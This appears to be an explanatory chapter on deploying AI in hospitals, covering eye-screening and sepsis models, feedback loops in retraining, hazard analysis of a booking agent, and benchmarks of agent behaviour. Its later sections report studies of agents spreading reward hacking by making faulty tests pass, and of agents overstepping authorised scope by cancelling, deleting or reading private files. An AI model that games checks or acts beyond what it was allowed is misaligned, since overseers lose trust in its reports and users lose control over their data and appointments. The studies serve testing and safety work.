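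A system can also be accurate and still fit badly into the place where people use it. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, often waiting a week or two for an answer. Google's deep-learning system could, in principle, give an answer in under ten minutes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that were trying the system. Their visits took place over eight months, alongside a separate study of the system's accuracy.

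Google had trained its medical AI on high-quality scans and designed it to reject poor ones. In the clinics, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Staff told those patients to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease. Slow internet connections added to the delays, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

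*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients and found the system 94.7 per cent accurate for disease that threatens sight. That figure does not show how hard a referral could be for a patient without a car. The researchers who visited the clinics noticed this problem and changed the procedure. Eye specialists began to review rejected images alongside the patient's medical records, so that a rejection no longer led automatically to a referral (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

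### How many alarms are right

Even if a system detects cases equally well in two places, its alarms can be much less reliable in one of them. Suppose the hypothetical hospital buys an alarm that predicts which inpatients will deteriorate. Its sensitivity is 80 per cent and its specificity, the share of stable patients for whom it stays silent, is 90 per cent. The supplier tested it on a ward where 20 per cent of patients deteriorate, but the hospital installs it on one where 5 per cent do. For every 1,000 patients:

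| | 20 per cent deteriorate | 5 per cent deteriorate |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 200 | 50 |
| Correct alarms (80 per cent of them) | 160 | 40 |
| Patients who stay stable | 800 | 950 |
| False alarms (10 per cent of them) | 80 | 95 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 160 of 240, or 67 per cent | 40 of 135, or 30 per cent |

If p is the share of patients who deteriorate, the share of alarms that are right, called the positive predictive value, is

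(sensitivity × p) ÷ (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

On the second ward, seven alarms in ten will be false, even though the alarm works exactly as the supplier described. The hospital should therefore estimate p on the ward where it plans to use the alarm and do this calculation before buying.

Google's eye-screening system shows the same effect. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked a sample of 4,537 patients after the system had screened more than 600,000. For severe disease, sensitivity was 97.0 per cent and specificity 96.4 per cent, but because only 3.7 per cent of patients with usable images had severe disease, only 50.7 per cent of the system's severe grades were right. That may be a good trade-off for a screening programme. Among patients with usable images, the system graded every severe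 case it missed as moderate, which still led to a referral.

### What recent evaluations found

Epic has since replaced its sepsis model with a second version, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. The new version did better than the old one at every site. The results still varied widely, even though the researchers set each site's alarm threshold to catch 60 per cent of the sepsis cases they analysed:

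| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Patients with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score needed to trigger an alarm (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of patients with alarms who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of a usable score | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

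A hospital can't use its own sepsis rate and another hospital's accuracy figures to work out how well the model will perform there. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60 per cent of its cases. MetroHealth had less than half Michigan's rate of sepsis, yet its alarms were right more often, because the model's specificity was 96 per cent there and 83 per cent at Michigan.

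The last row reflects missing data. The model gives unreliable scores in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. Michigan's 60 per cent would fall to about 42 per cent if it were calculated over all its sepsis cases, including the 30.1 per cent with no usable score. When the researchers compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity, performance closely followed each group's underlying sepsis rate, with no major departures.

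Eye-screening systems show larger differences between groups. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of eight commercial systems on images from 202,886 screening visits in north-east London. The vendors had not trained their systems on these images and did not see the human grades. Sensitivity for disease serious enough to refer ranged from 83.7 to 98.7 per cent. The systems wrongly flagged between 4.3 and 61.4 per cent of people with no retinopathy, and a single system's rate differed by as much as 44 percentage points between subgroups.

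All eight systems had European safety certification or were awaiting it, so a clinic could not have used certification alone to decide which one to buy. The researchers had invited 25 vendors, and those that expected poor results could decline. Few hospitals could repeat a test this large, but a regional screening service could run one for all its clinics.

Poor images are also a problem. In the Indian sample, the system could not grade 20.9 per cent of images for retinopathy, compared with 13.1 per cent for human graders. It could not grade images for 32.5 per cent of patients over 60, compared with 14.9 per cent of younger patients. The high accuracy that Brant and colleagues report applies only to images the system could grade, so it excludes a larger share of older patients.

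Medical chatbots can also lack information when the public uses them. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes chatbots that identified medical problems with 95 per cent accuracy in the laboratory but did much worse when volunteers asked for help in their own words. Newer models may do better, but they can't consider a symptom the patient doesn't mention unless they ask about it.

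### What more data cannot fix

Local records can correct a badly chosen threshold, and records from more hospitals can reduce reliance on one hospital's habits. Neither helps with a fact that nobody records, such as the widower's daughter moving abroad. Suppose 100 patients have identical records, but half of them live alone. If 30 per cent of those living alone return to the hospital, compared with 10 per cent of the others, the best score a model can give any of the 100 is 20 per cent. More records of the same kind would only make that figure more precise. To tell the two groups apart, someone has to start asking patients whether they live alone and recording the answers.

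Other outcomes are missing from the data because of the decision itself. In the 2026 sepsis study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. If doctors missed a case, the study recorded it as "no sepsis" and counted a low score from the model as correct. Adding hospitals that use the same definition would repeat the error. Doctors could read the full notes of a random sample of patients who had neither an alarm nor treatment, although they would find only the signs that someone had written down.

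The pneumonia records have a similar gap, because nobody can see how a patient in intensive care would have fared at home. Randomly assigning patients to intensive care or home would show the average difference, but Caruana and colleagues point out that this is usually unethical.

Telephone calls are easier to test, since the hospital can't call everyone. It could set aside 200 of its 2,000 calls, assign them by lottery among the lower-ranked patients, and compare those picked with those not picked. If 10 per cent of these patients would normally return, about 20 of the 200 would return without a call, so one year's lottery could detect only a large benefit. To detect a smaller one, the hospital would have to run the lottery for several years or jointly with other hospitals.

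## Tracing indirect effects before deployment

Once the nurses start calling patients, the calls change the records that the hospital will use to train the next version of its system. Suppose 100 heart patients and 100 surgical patients go home each year, and the nurses have time to call only one group. Without calls, 30 of the heart patients return to the hospital, and with calls, 15 do. For the surgical patients the figures are 20 and 10. The first model learns from records made before the launch, so it ranks the heart patients higher. After that, the hospital retrains it every year on the latest year's records alone:

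| Year | Group the nurses call | Heart patients who return | Surgical patients who return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heart | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| 2 | Surgical | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| 3 | Heart | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| 4 | Surgical | 30 | 10 | 40 |

The calls worked, so the retrained model scores the heart patients at 15 per cent, and they lose their calls in the second year. That score is accurate only for heart patients who get a call. In every second year, five more people return than if the hospital had kept the first model.

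The analyst can discover this before launch by asking who will act on each prediction, and what next year's records will look like if the action succeeds. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review that also uses hospital readmission as an example, Fybish and Susnjak (2026) warn that retraining on successful interventions can make a model underestimate risk, and that some models switch back and forth. They add that patients may react too. A man who knows that high-risk patients get extra care might exaggerate his symptoms at discharge.

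A useful model can also look inaccurate because doctors act on its predictions. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors treat the patients it flags, their blood pressure doesn't drop, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. The hospital might then stop using a tool that was helping.

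In other cases a prediction causes the outcome it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients whose chance of survival a model puts at 10 per cent or more. The model estimates 9 per cent for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so he doesn't get ECMO, and he dies. After enough such deaths, the retrained model puts the chance of survival for patients like him at zero. If ECMO machines improve in the meantime, these patients' records won't show it, because they were never treated with one.

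One fix is to predict what will happen under a specified treatment. The call list would then rank patients by their risk of returning if nobody calls them. To estimate that risk, the hospital must record who got a call and either assign some calls at random or assume it has recorded everything that influenced both the call and the outcome. The lottery for 200 calls would supply some of the data.

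Several models in one hospital can also interfere with each other. *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023) simulated three situations: retraining a model, introducing one model after another, and acting on one model while a second is in use. If a deterioration alarm leads doctors to keep patients in longer, for example, a model that predicts readmission will score patients who are healthier at discharge than those it was trained on.

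### When retraining settles down

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) states the problem in general terms. It defines a prediction as performative if the prediction influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Machine learning usually assumes that cases come from one fixed distribution. The paper replaces that distribution with D(θ), the distribution of cases that results when people use a model with settings θ. A model's performative risk, PR(θ), is its average error on cases drawn from D(θ).

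A performatively optimal model has the lowest possible performative risk, PR(θ), while a performatively stable model performs best on the cases its own deployment produces, so retraining on those cases returns the same model.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives the example of a platform that displays a video more prominently when it expects people to watch for longer. Suppose the average watch time in minutes is

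watch time = 10 + 0.5 × prediction.

If the platform starts by predicting 0, people watch for 10 minutes. It retrains and predicts 10, and people watch for 15. The next predictions are 15 and 17.5, and each round halves the remaining distance to 20. A prediction of 20 produces 10 + 10 = 20 minutes, so retraining no longer changes it.

With a base of a and a factor of b, the stable prediction is a ÷ (1 − b), and each retraining multiplies the distance from it by b. The sequence therefore settles only if b lies between −1 and 1:

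| Factor b | Successive predictions, starting from 0 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Settles at 20 |
| 1 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | Rises forever, and no stable point exists |
| 1.5 | 10, 25, 47.5, 81.25 | Rises faster and faster |
| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | Settles at about 6.7 |
| −1 | 10, 0, 10, 0 | Alternates forever |

Perdomo and colleagues prove a broader version. Let ε be the most the distribution can move for each unit of change in the model's settings. Let γ be the least the loss function curves, and β the fastest its slope can change. If ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. For squared error in the video example, γ and β are equal, so the condition holds when the factor is smaller than 1 in size. If any one of the conditions fails, retraining never settles in some cases.

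Sharp cut-offs are one reason retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0. The hospital's list also has a cut-off, because a nurse either calls a patient or doesn't, and this is why the two groups kept trading places.

Hardt shows that two retrainings are enough to measure the factor. In the sequence 0, 10, 15, the second step is half the first, so b is 0.5 and the platform can go straight to 20. The method works even when each step is larger than the last, as long as the effect stays the same from one round to the next.

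Hardt also controls strong feedback by penalising large predictions. With b at 1.5 and a penalty that halves each retrained prediction, the predictions go from 0 to 5 to 8.75 and eventually settle at 20. People then watch for 10 + 30 = 40 minutes, so the prediction is half the true figure. If the factor is the same for every video, though, the model still ranks the videos by their underlying appeal. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the convergence results to systems that learn continuously. It covers any algorithm whose average shortfall against the best fixed model shrinks to zero.

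A stable prediction isn't necessarily optimal. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose chance of heads is 0.7, plus a tenth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 0.5. The stable prediction is 72.2 per cent, and the coin then lands heads 72.2 per cent of the time. The optimal prediction is 75 per cent, although the coin then lands heads only 72.5 per cent of the time. The optimal prediction has a slightly lower average squared error, 0.2000 against 0.2006, because it makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict. The gap can be far larger. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods that look for a stable model end up at the one with the highest performative risk.

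Even an optimal model is optimal only in its accuracy. A hospital could make its model more accurate by neglecting every patient with a high score, because more of them would then return as predicted. So the hospital has to track patient outcomes separately from the model's error.

### When a system chooses where people look

Some systems also determine which facts people collect. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models software that sends police to places where they have recorded crime before. The model is an urn that starts with a red ball for each past crime in area A and a black ball for each in area B. Each day the police draw a ball to decide where to go, then put it back. If they find a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour, but they learn nothing about the area they didn't visit.

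Suppose officers find crime on 10 per cent of visits to area A and 11 per cent of visits to area B. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run the police will go only to B. If the two rates are equal, the split of visits settles at a random value that depends partly on the balls in the urn at the start, so the police never learn that the areas are alike. In a simulation based on two districts of Oakland, California, 56.7 per cent of officers should have gone to the district with more crime, based on the true rates, but the urn model ended up sending all of them there. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but didn't remove it.

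The fix is to discount the crimes officers find in places they visit often. If they go to A 90 per cent of the time, the analyst discards 90 per cent of the crimes they discover there and 10 per cent of those they discover in B. Equal crime rates then produce equal counts, because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. In simulations, this also brought PredPol, a commercial system that police in Los Angeles used at the time, close to the right split. The proof assumes that police find crime, and residents report it, at its true rate, but Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting is skewed.

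The hospital could create a similar loop by accident. A nurse on a call hears about a sore leg and types it into the record. If the model uses such entries, patients who got a call will look sicker than those who didn't, so they will get more calls. The added entries raise scores while successful calls lower them, and the analyst can't determine which effect is larger by reasoning alone. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) therefore uses intervention to detect whether predictions are changing outcomes. At the least, the hospital should label every entry that came from a call.

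### A hazard analysis of the booking agent

The hospital's agent acts on appointments directly, so people have more to trace. Listing everything its actions might affect would never end, as the designers of R2D1 discovered. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of safety engineer Nancy Leveson's work, works backward from the harm instead. *RL-STPA* (2026) explains that STPA treats an accident as a failure of control rather than a chain of broken parts, and adapts the method's five steps to AI systems that learn by trial and error. For the booking agent, the steps might go as follows.

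**Losses and hazards.** The staff first agree on which losses they can't accept. One is that a patient gets sicker for lack of care, and another is that a patient spends a day and a fare on a useless journey. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if other conditions are bad enough. One hazard here is that a patient who needs a visit has none booked, and another is that she has one booked but no way to get to it.

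**Control structure.** Next they draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. The nurse instructs the agent, and the agent reports to the nurse. The agent books and cancels visits in the hospital's diary, which it can also read. The diary sends cancellations to the transport office, which cancels the rides. No arrow runs from the transport office back to the agent or the nurse, so neither will learn that a ride has been cancelled.

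**Unsafe control actions.** The staff then take each action and ask in which circumstances it would create a hazard. STPA uses four standard prompts:

| Prompt | What could happen with "cancel a visit" |
|---|---|
| The agent does it when it shouldn't | It cancels a wound check to free a slot for a routine review |
| The agent doesn't do it when it should | A patient is back on a ward, but his clinic visit stays in the diary and nobody else can use the slot |
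| The agent does it too early, too late or in the wrong order | It cancels the old visit before it has secured a new one, and someone else takes the new slot |
| The agent stops too soon or continues too long | It moves half of a clinic's patients to another day and then stops |

**Causal scenarios.** For each unsafe action, the staff ask how it could come about. The agent might cancel in the wrong order because it read the diary ten minutes ago and a clerk has since filled the slot. Or it might move a woman's visit correctly, in a single step, while the diary treats the move as a cancellation and a new booking. The transport office then correctly cancels her ride for the cancelled visit, but nobody orders another for the new one. In discussing AI that escapes its operators' control, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also points out that a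 loss can follow even when every component works properly.

**Safety requirements.** Finally, the staff turn each hazard and unsafe action into a rule. The agent must hold the new slot before it releases the old one. The transport office must report every cancelled ride, and someone must be assigned to read the reports. For advanced AI in general, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the rule that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed what the deployed model can do. A hospital that upgrades its agent's model without repeating the analysis would break that rule.

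Language models can help with this work, but they need checking too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an AI tool for STPA, then applies STPA to the tool itself. The hazards it found include an unlogged call to the model, a report emailed with unresolved errors, and a doctored system description that steered the analysis.

Pre-mortems are quicker. The people involved imagine that a year has passed and the agent has failed badly, and each writes down why. A clerk might write that staff stopped trusting the diary and began keeping a paper copy, a problem no one would find by checking the agent's actions one at a time. But a pre-mortem finds only the problems that participants think of, and they could easily miss the wrong-order cancellation.

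An impact assessment covers who the system will affect, including people who never use it, and what they could lose. It might include the patient's son, who takes unpaid leave to drive her and needs a week's notice of any change. It is less likely to reveal that the diary treats a move as a cancellation. It makes sense to do the pre-mortem and the impact assessment first, then add their findings to the list of losses that STPA starts with.

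The examples from the AI tool show what STPA can find, but they don't show that it finds more than the alternatives. A hospital could compare the methods on its own agent by giving three separate teams the same description and having each team use a different method. Someone outside the teams would then merge their lists and mark the hazards that only one team found. The number of hazards alone would be misleading if one team listed ten trivial problems and another found the missing ride.

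### Whether AI can forecast the effects

An agent could in principle do some of this work itself by predicting the result of each action before taking it, but recent studies suggest it would often predict badly when other people are involved.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, tested language models on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and then carry them out together. A model trained on records of human games predicted the whole next board correctly 65.1 per cent of the time when it received every player's orders. When it received only one player's orders, as a real player would, its accuracy fell to 20.8 per cent overall and 1.8 per cent in the phases where players' moves collide most. More data and larger models did little to close the gap.

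The researchers then changed that player's orders and used the game's rules to work out what would have happened. When the change made no difference to the next board, the model still predicted one 59.6 per cent of the time. When the model had the other players' orders, this fell to 29.4 per cent. The model also overestimated how well plans would turn out. As an agent chose among more options, the predicted gain kept growing but the actual gain did not. The booking agent is in the same position as that player, because clerks, drivers and patients all take actions it can't see.

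A better simulator may not help an agent that can't use it well. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave agents an exact copy of their environment so they could try out actions before taking them. GPT-5 used the copy in 21 per cent of these tasks, and its success rate rose only from 47 to 48 per cent. Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly all of them, and its success rate fell from 35 to 27 per cent. Agents tended to simulate repeatedly without making progress, or to misread the results. Forcing every agent to simulate before acting made average performance worse. Stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the rates are out of date, but giving an agent a test copy still doesn't show that it will use the copy well.

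Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, measured how much agents gain from imagining the results of actions when choosing what to do in a simulated household. Showing the agents the true result of each option raised the share of correct choices by 8 to 11 percentage points, while letting them write their own predictions changed it by at most 1.2 points. The predictions were often wrong about what mattered most, which was whether the action would work at all.

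Over whole tasks, however, predicting results raised one model's success rate from 81.3 to 90.3 per cent, even though two thirds of the objects it predicted were not there. Just repeating its earlier observations to it produced two thirds of that gain. Chen and Chen conclude that prediction helps mainly by restating information the agent already has. They also found that the smallest model chose better by 5 points when given a larger model's predictions.

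So the hospital can reasonably ask a model, preferably not the one that runs the agent, to suggest side effects for the hazard analysis. The hospital should then check each suggestion in a test copy of the diary and the transport system. It should place the least trust in a forecast that nothing else will change.

### Effects that pass between agents

All of this concerns one agent at a time, but a hospital may run dozens that read each other's work, and agents can behave differently together than alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether cheating spreads among agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The rules forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made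 the faulty test pass.

When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the agents that later saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

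In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it there went on to cheat. When the record showed that a cheat had been accepted but that an audit had then reversed the decision, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. The record seems to give agents both permission to cheat and a method that works, and a rejection removes only the permission.

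Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. The share of cheats rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent in three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share of cheats after three rounds was 12 per cent. In a separate experiment with teams, agents ignored warnings more often when the system had already accepted the cheat. After a warning, 82 per cent of agents copied an accepted cheat, compared with 20 per cent for a cheat that had no label.

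The evidence on whether the habit lasts is mixed. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the networks, all 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem obeyed the rule.

Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, though the main effect appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so these results don't settle which models are safe. Every task was a programming problem, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first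 cheat, so the percentages may not carry over to appointments.

A hospital could easily have the same route for cheating to spread. Suppose one booking agent marks a routine visit as urgent to get a patient an early slot, and the diary accepts it. Other agents that read the log could then copy the trick. Testing any one agent with an empty log would miss the problem. Staff should draw the log as another arrow in the control structure and, before launch, run several agents together with such an entry already in the log. Vaid recommends that a system mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden checks, and that warnings reach the other agents before then. It is still unclear whether deleting a rejected cheat from the shared record would stop other agents from copying it.

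## Testing for missed context before release

A hazard analysis lists what the hospital's booking agent must not do, and a test shows whether the agent does any of it. Checking that the agent finishes its work isn't enough, as Emily found with her inbox.

Zhang and colleagues turned cases like hers into a benchmark called AuthorizationBench, a fixed set of test tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Their method is simple enough for a hospital to copy.

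### Building the test

Each task starts from a contract with three parts. One for the booking agent might look like this:

| Part of the contract | Example |
|---|---|
| Instruction | "See which of Thursday's follow-ups could wait until next month." |
| Completion criteria | The nurse gets a correct list of the visits that could wait |
| Out-of-scope actions | The agent moves or cancels a visit, or writes to a patient |

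The agent sees only the instruction. After the run, a judge (another language model in AuthorizationBench) reads the record and checks separately whether the agent met the completion criteria and whether it took any out-of-scope actions. A run can therefore complete the task and still count as overstepping. A person labelled 100 of the runs without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with the judge on overstepping in 97.

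The tester then builds a sandbox, a closed copy of the agent's working environment with invented records. The sandbox must allow the agent to cancel visits, because otherwise the test would measure the access restrictions and not the agent's behaviour. The agent must also be able to finish the task without cancelling anything. Zhang and colleagues had a separate model check both paths step by step before they accepted a task.

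It is worth checking that an agent can finish each task by a permitted path, because the tester learns little about its judgement if it oversteps when it has no other way to finish. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, built a similar benchmark of 648 tasks. When people audited 20 of them, they judged the permitted path feasible in only 14.

The sandbox also needs a user the agent can ask. In AuthorizationBench, a language model plays the user and replies only when the agent contacts it. It approves proposals that are within scope, refuses those that are not, and never reveals the limits of that scope unprompted. The run continues after the task is complete because some agents exceed their scope while tidying up.

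Finally, each task puts the agent under some pressure to overstep. Zhang and colleagues list 14 kinds of pressure, most of them ordinary. The instruction may be vague, an expired request may remain in the agent's memory, or the permitted route may take more steps than a forbidden shortcut. The hospital could plant a note from last month asking the agent to clear a doctor's Thursdays, and a newer entry showing that the doctor is back from leave.

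### How often agents overstepped

AuthorizationBench has 286 tasks, 26 of them in healthcare. Zhang and colleagues built 44 from documented cases and made the other 242 by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure. They ran every task with four models in three agent frameworks, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. They tested each combination at low and high reasoning effort, which is how much a model works through a problem before it acts. That made 24 configurations and 6,864 runs.

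Agents overstepped in 19.2 per cent of runs. Rates ranged from 10.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 per cent for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's framework. Averaged over both effort levels, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5 per cent of runs in OpenAI's framework and 18.9 per cent in Anthropic's, so a hospital should test the model inside the software it will use.

Agents overstepped their scope in 19.1 per cent of the runs they completed, almost exactly the overall rate, so finishing a task did not indicate that an agent had stayed within it. Agents also overstepped in some runs they never finished. One agent had to find a sales target in its workspace, but it searched the user's home directory, read a private finance file there and ran out of steps.

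More reasoning made no overall difference, with an average rate of 19.3 per cent at low effort and 19.1 per cent at high effort, but the effect varied by model. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0 to 13.9 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2 to 19.6 per cent. One plausible explanation is that extra reasoning helps an agent find a way to its goal, whether or not that way stays within what the user allowed.

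Zhang and colleagues also compared 87 pairs of tasks in which one version contained a malicious instruction planted by an outsider and the other contained only ordinary pressure. Agents overstepped in 17.6 per cent of runs with the planted instruction and 23.5 per cent of runs with ordinary pressure. A supplier who tests an agent only against attackers therefore misses the more common problem, which is overstepping under ordinary pressure.

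Agents overstepped in 14.0 per cent of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6 per cent of the other runs. This correlation held after the researchers adjusted for the model, framework, effort level and type of task, but the agents chose when to ask, and they may have asked more readily on tasks where the boundary was easy to see. In 214 of the 313 runs that contained both a question and an overstep, every question came after the first overstep, too late to prevent it. A tester could check whether asking reduces overstepping by requiring agents to ask before they change anything in a random half of the runs. Even then, the result might not hold for real users, because the simulated user always refuses what it should refuse, while a nurse in the middle of a drug round may approve a request without considering it.

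### Listing what the agent may do

A list of forbidden actions misses any action that nobody thought to forbid. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a benchmark of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks that instead lists the changes the user has authorised for each task. A program counts every other change in the log as a violation. In one task, the user asks the agent to cancel a single meeting in a series. If the agent then cancels the whole series as well, the program catches the second cancellation even if nobody had predicted it.

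Across 11 models, 15.2 per cent of runs included an unauthorised change. The rate was 38.8 per cent when the request was ambiguous, for example when it could refer to either of two emails with the same subject, although the models had been instructed to ask a question in such cases. Unauthorised changes were about twice as common when the item belonged to a series or had related records in another tool as when it stood alone. The hospital's diary is linked to the transport office, so tests on isolated appointments would make its agent look better than it is.

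This method suits a diary because a program can compare every change with a list. The method doesn't measure harm, so an unrequested but welcome correction counts the same as a cancelled operation.

Whichever list testers use, they should report overstepping and task completion together, because an agent that does little has few chances to overstep. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 2.9 per cent of runs, but it completed only 27 per cent of its tasks.

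### Reading limits and inferring them

A tester can spoil a benchmark by stating too clearly what the agent is allowed to do. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, found this while building OverEager-Gen, which tests whether programming agents do more than the user asked. In a typical task, the user asks for a quick tidy-up of a folder that holds junk, project files and an old-looking file with the only copy of a live system's passwords. A careful agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest.

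The researchers wrote three scripts, one cautious, one moderate and one overeager, to check that each scenario could distinguish careful agents from careless ones. They kept a scenario only if the overeager script broke every limit the cautious one broke and at least one more.

They also wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that one included a passage stating what the user had consented to. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, ran both versions with three different models:

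| Model in Claude Code | Overstepped with the scope stated | Overstepped without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Testing GLM-4.6 only with the passage in place would have produced a perfect score. Such a test measures whether the agent can compare each action with a text in front of it, but not whether it can infer from the situation that a file with "old" in its name may still matter. Users mostly depend on the second ability, because they rarely write out their limits. A nurse who asks which visits could wait doesn't add that nobody should cancel them. In AM-Bench, too, agents nearly always broke restrictions that the researchers had removed from their instructions.

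The hospital should therefore test its agent on requests worded the way its staff word them. It can then add the limits and run the same requests again. If the rate drops sharply, it should put those limits in the agent's standing instructions, which takes almost no effort.

It should not expect too much from them. Qu and colleagues also ran 500 scenarios that varied in wording, in the files present and in how clearly they stated the scope. GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4 per cent of these runs when the scope was unstated and 11.8 per cent when it was explicit, a gap that could be chance. The researchers consider the 76 pairs especially sensitive, and the rates for them vary between rounds. In another round, MiniMax-M2.7's rate without the passage was only 6.6 per cent.

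The 11.8 per cent matters more to a hospital than the size of the gap, because it shows that agents also break limits they can read. In one scenario with explicit limits, an agent running in a different framework deleted a folder containing a file marked "do not delete". It is also impossible to write down every limit in advance.

### Noticing a harm and paying to avoid it

An agent can cause harm while acting within its authority. If the nurse has told it to free a slot on Tuesday, it is allowed to move a visit, but it might choose the wrong one. It might not have considered that one patient's daughter has taken the day off to drive her. Or it might have considered this and moved that visit anyway, because moving another would take more work. Both mistakes affect the patient in the same way, but they need different fixes.

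Two benchmarks about animals test for these failures separately. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents take account of a harm that nobody mentions. In its benchmark, Travel Agent Compassion (TAC), a user asks for something like an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the agent can book a bullfight, a flamenco show or one of several other outings. The request doesn't mention animals, and the researchers wrote the descriptions so that the harmful option fits the request best.

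None of the ten models avoided the harmful options more often than random picking would, which is 65 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided them in 64.7 per cent of runs, and the other nine did significantly worse, with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 lowest at 19 per cent. When the agent's instructions described its employer as a company that cares about "the people, animals, and places" a trip affects, the rates rose by 17 to 77 percentage points. The models were evidently able to take animals into account but mostly didn't do so by default.

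The comparison with chance is harsh on the models, because an agent that simply picked the best match for the request would also fall below 65 per cent. The researchers have not yet measured what human travel agents would book. The test has only 13 basic scenarios, and results vary widely within a category. The models avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83 per cent of the time, but avoided a marine park in Orlando only 1 per cent.

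In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), a model drives tractors to bring in a corn harvest. When an animal blocks the way, the game stops and names it, so the model doesn't have to notice the animal itself. The model can then drive over the animal without penalty or swerve, which usually uses 2 units of fuel out of about 200. Hitting a rock uses 10 units and damages the tractor. All nine models avoided rocks at least 99 per cent of the time, so they understood the controls and the penalties, and misreading the game does not explain why they drove over a pig when they did.

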